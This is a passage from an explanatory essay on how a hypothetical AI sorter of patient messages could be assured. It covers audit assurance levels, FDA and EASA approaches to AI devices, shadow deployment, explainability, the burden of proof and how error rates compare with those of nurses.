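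In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues called level 1 the peak of current practice and recommended it as the minimum for frontier developers, with level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They expected level 2 to become practical by the middle of the year. In their summary they describe levels 3 and 4 as not yet feasible, though in the detailed discussion they call level 3 only very difficult. They thought that with heavy investment, level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 late that year. Under the AI Act, no notified body assesses a general-purpose model, so in the EU these audits still depend largely on developers' consent.

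Even a level 4 audit of the developer wouldn't reveal how often the sorter misplaces chest pain, so it can't replace a test of the sorter. But the audit can supply facts that no such test would reveal, such as a mistake like Google's accidental penalty on a model's written reasoning, which would show up only in the training records.

Some of the paper's many authors work for organisations that assess or insure AI, so they have an interest in more auditing. But the paper acknowledges that current auditing is weak and that level 1 would not count as an audit under some other industries' standards.

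### Waiting until the evidence exists

Medical device law is the clearest example of a rule that delays a product's release. In the United States, a company generally needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can sell a device for a medical use. The FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reported after the agency's August 2026 discussion paper that none of them used generative AI. A few generative AI products have "breakthrough" status, which does not allow a company to sell them. One is software that drafts radiology reports, as *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) announced in November.

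The case for waiting is that some harm can't be undone, and that makers have the most reason to gather evidence when they can't sell a product without it. Promises to monitor a product later offer weaker assurance. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their products keep working well, but in her experience "that's not always happening."

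Waiting can also harm patients. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a poorly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools. The Chamber represents device makers, but the point is fair. If the sorter would catch urgent messages that nurses now reach too late, each month of delay harms some patients.

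A ban on one product may also push people towards something worse. A lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive said that most companies are working on generative tools that avoid device regulation, such as administrative software. Patients can also ask an uncertified general chatbot whether their chest pain can wait.

The FDA is trying a compromise in its *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*. Selected makers can ask the agency not to enforce certain requirements, including authorisation before sale, while they collect data from real patients. The FDA expects to choose up to about ten makers in each of four areas, such as diabetes and depression, and expects them to apply for authorisation later. One participant offers cognitive behavioural therapy by phone with an AI voice agent. Devices that could pose a serious risk to patients are not eligible, so a tool for sorting patients that might delay treatment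 for a heart attack would probably not qualify. That limit is sensible, but data from low-risk uses won't show whether high-risk uses are safe.

### What the FDA and EASA accept

The FDA may eventually accept less certainty before sale for some generative devices. It raised the idea in a discussion paper on 18 August 2026, which Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) summarises. The discussion paper grades risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The sorter would rank high on both, since nobody checks a "routine" label before it delays a message. The paper also notes that tools that decide when a patient needs more urgent care can do harm by reacting too little or too much.

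The FDA is considering an assessment loosely modelled on how doctors qualify. A device would first undergo benchmark tests of its knowledge, analysis and safety. The maker would then confirm the results in conditions closer to real care. One method is "shadow deployment", in which the device runs in a live clinic without affecting anyone's treatment. The sorter could label every message for three months while nurses kept sorting them as before, and doctors could then compare the two sets of decisions. At six urgent messages a day, the trial would cover about 540 urgent messages. If the sorter misplaced none of them, the result would support a maximum error rate of about one in 180 for urgent messages, well short of one in 500.

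The FDA's most important question is whether stronger monitoring after sale could make up for a gap like that. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, by the consultancy Innolitics, welcomes the idea as the part likely to matter most. Lenz (2026) is more doubtful in *Regulating a Moving Target*. She writes that the FDA has suggested similar trades before but has been reluctant to make them. She also points out that the FDA's paper doesn't explain how makers should derive the acceptance criteria, which have been the hardest row of the certificate to fill.

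FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the web page that introduces the discussion paper, states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and sets no expectations about evidence. The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI* from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could take months or years. But the law firm finds no sign of a separate standard of evidence for generative devices. It also reads the paper as clearly stating that the manufacturer must evaluate the finished device, not just rely on an assessment of the model inside it.

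Aviation has more detailed guidance, but for a narrower kind of AI. In 2024, the EU's aviation regulator, EASA, published a concept paper on machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. EASA expects the developer to define the system's operating conditions, show that the training data cover them, and freeze the model before approval. The paper also sets objectives for how explainable the system should be to engineers and users. In November 2025, EASA began consulting on formal specifications for trustworthy AI.

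This approach suits a camera system that recognises runways, because engineers can list the weather, light and approach angles it will meet. It would be much harder to apply to a language model that answers pilots' questions. The FDA seems more willing to consider products whose inputs nobody can list, and to rely on clinical evidence and monitoring instead.

### Where the positions part

When a system performs well, whether an explanation is still needed depends partly on who will use the explanation. Rudin describes a neural network for X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" in the image, which indicated the type of machine rather than the patient's illness. The network could have scored well in tests at the same hospital by using this shortcut. An explanation would have helped engineers discover that the good results might not carry over to a hospital with different machines.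 But the experiments with users suggest that a busy nurse may not benefit from a one-sentence explanation.

Patients may also be owed an explanation. The sorter decides who gets a nurse's attention first, and *"Just" accuracy?* argues that a fair procedure for sharing out medical resources requires explanations. Babic and colleagues, whom Pearson quotes on the news site HealthExec, think requiring explainable AI seldom helps health workers, but they would accept some loss of accuracy where procedural fairness is at stake. Error rates can't settle whether patients are owed explanations. But a false explanation would hardly make the procedure fair, so faithfulness matters here too.

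The dispute over process certificates is about what buyers infer from them. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor doesn't have to test the message sorter itself, and a clinic that doesn't know this may trust the product too much. Defenders answer that a well-run company is still less likely to ship a bad product or ignore complaints. The two sides could both be right. Showing clinic managers a certificate and asking what they think the auditor tested would be easy, and more useful than further argument. Stating an assurance level, and what an audit at that level can't detect, should reduce the misunderstanding.

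The burden of proof can decide the outcome even when everyone accepts the same evidence. Suppose the sorter has handled 100 urgent messages without a mistake. It stays off the market if its maker has to prove that the miss rate is below one in 500, but stays on if a regulator has to prove that the rate is above that. Rudin would put the burden on sellers of opaque models, partly because they profit from the model while other people suffer from its mistakes. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. That seems right, since the maker can produce the missing evidence far more easily than anyone else.

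Comparing AI with people is reasonable if somebody has measured both. Few clinics know how often their nurses reach urgent messages too late. A shadow deployment would measure this, along with the sorter's rate. The fair comparison is between nurses working alone and nurses working with the sorter, because the sorter may change how carefully nurses read messages.

Even then, an average error rate can hide who gets hurt. Suppose nurses at 1,000 clinics misplace one urgent message in 100, and the sorter misplaces one in 500. The sorter would cut misplaced messages from about 22,000 a year to about 4,400. But every copy of the sorter makes similar mistakes, whereas nurses' mistakes vary. Those 4,400 messages might come mostly from people who write poor English, and some of those people would be worse off than before.

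The comparison with doctors' exams has a similar weakness. An examiner can assume that a person who answers hard questions well will rarely fail easy ones, but Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues found that this did not hold for the language models they tested. A sorter could pass the doctors' exam and still misfile a message that any receptionist would take straight to a nurse.
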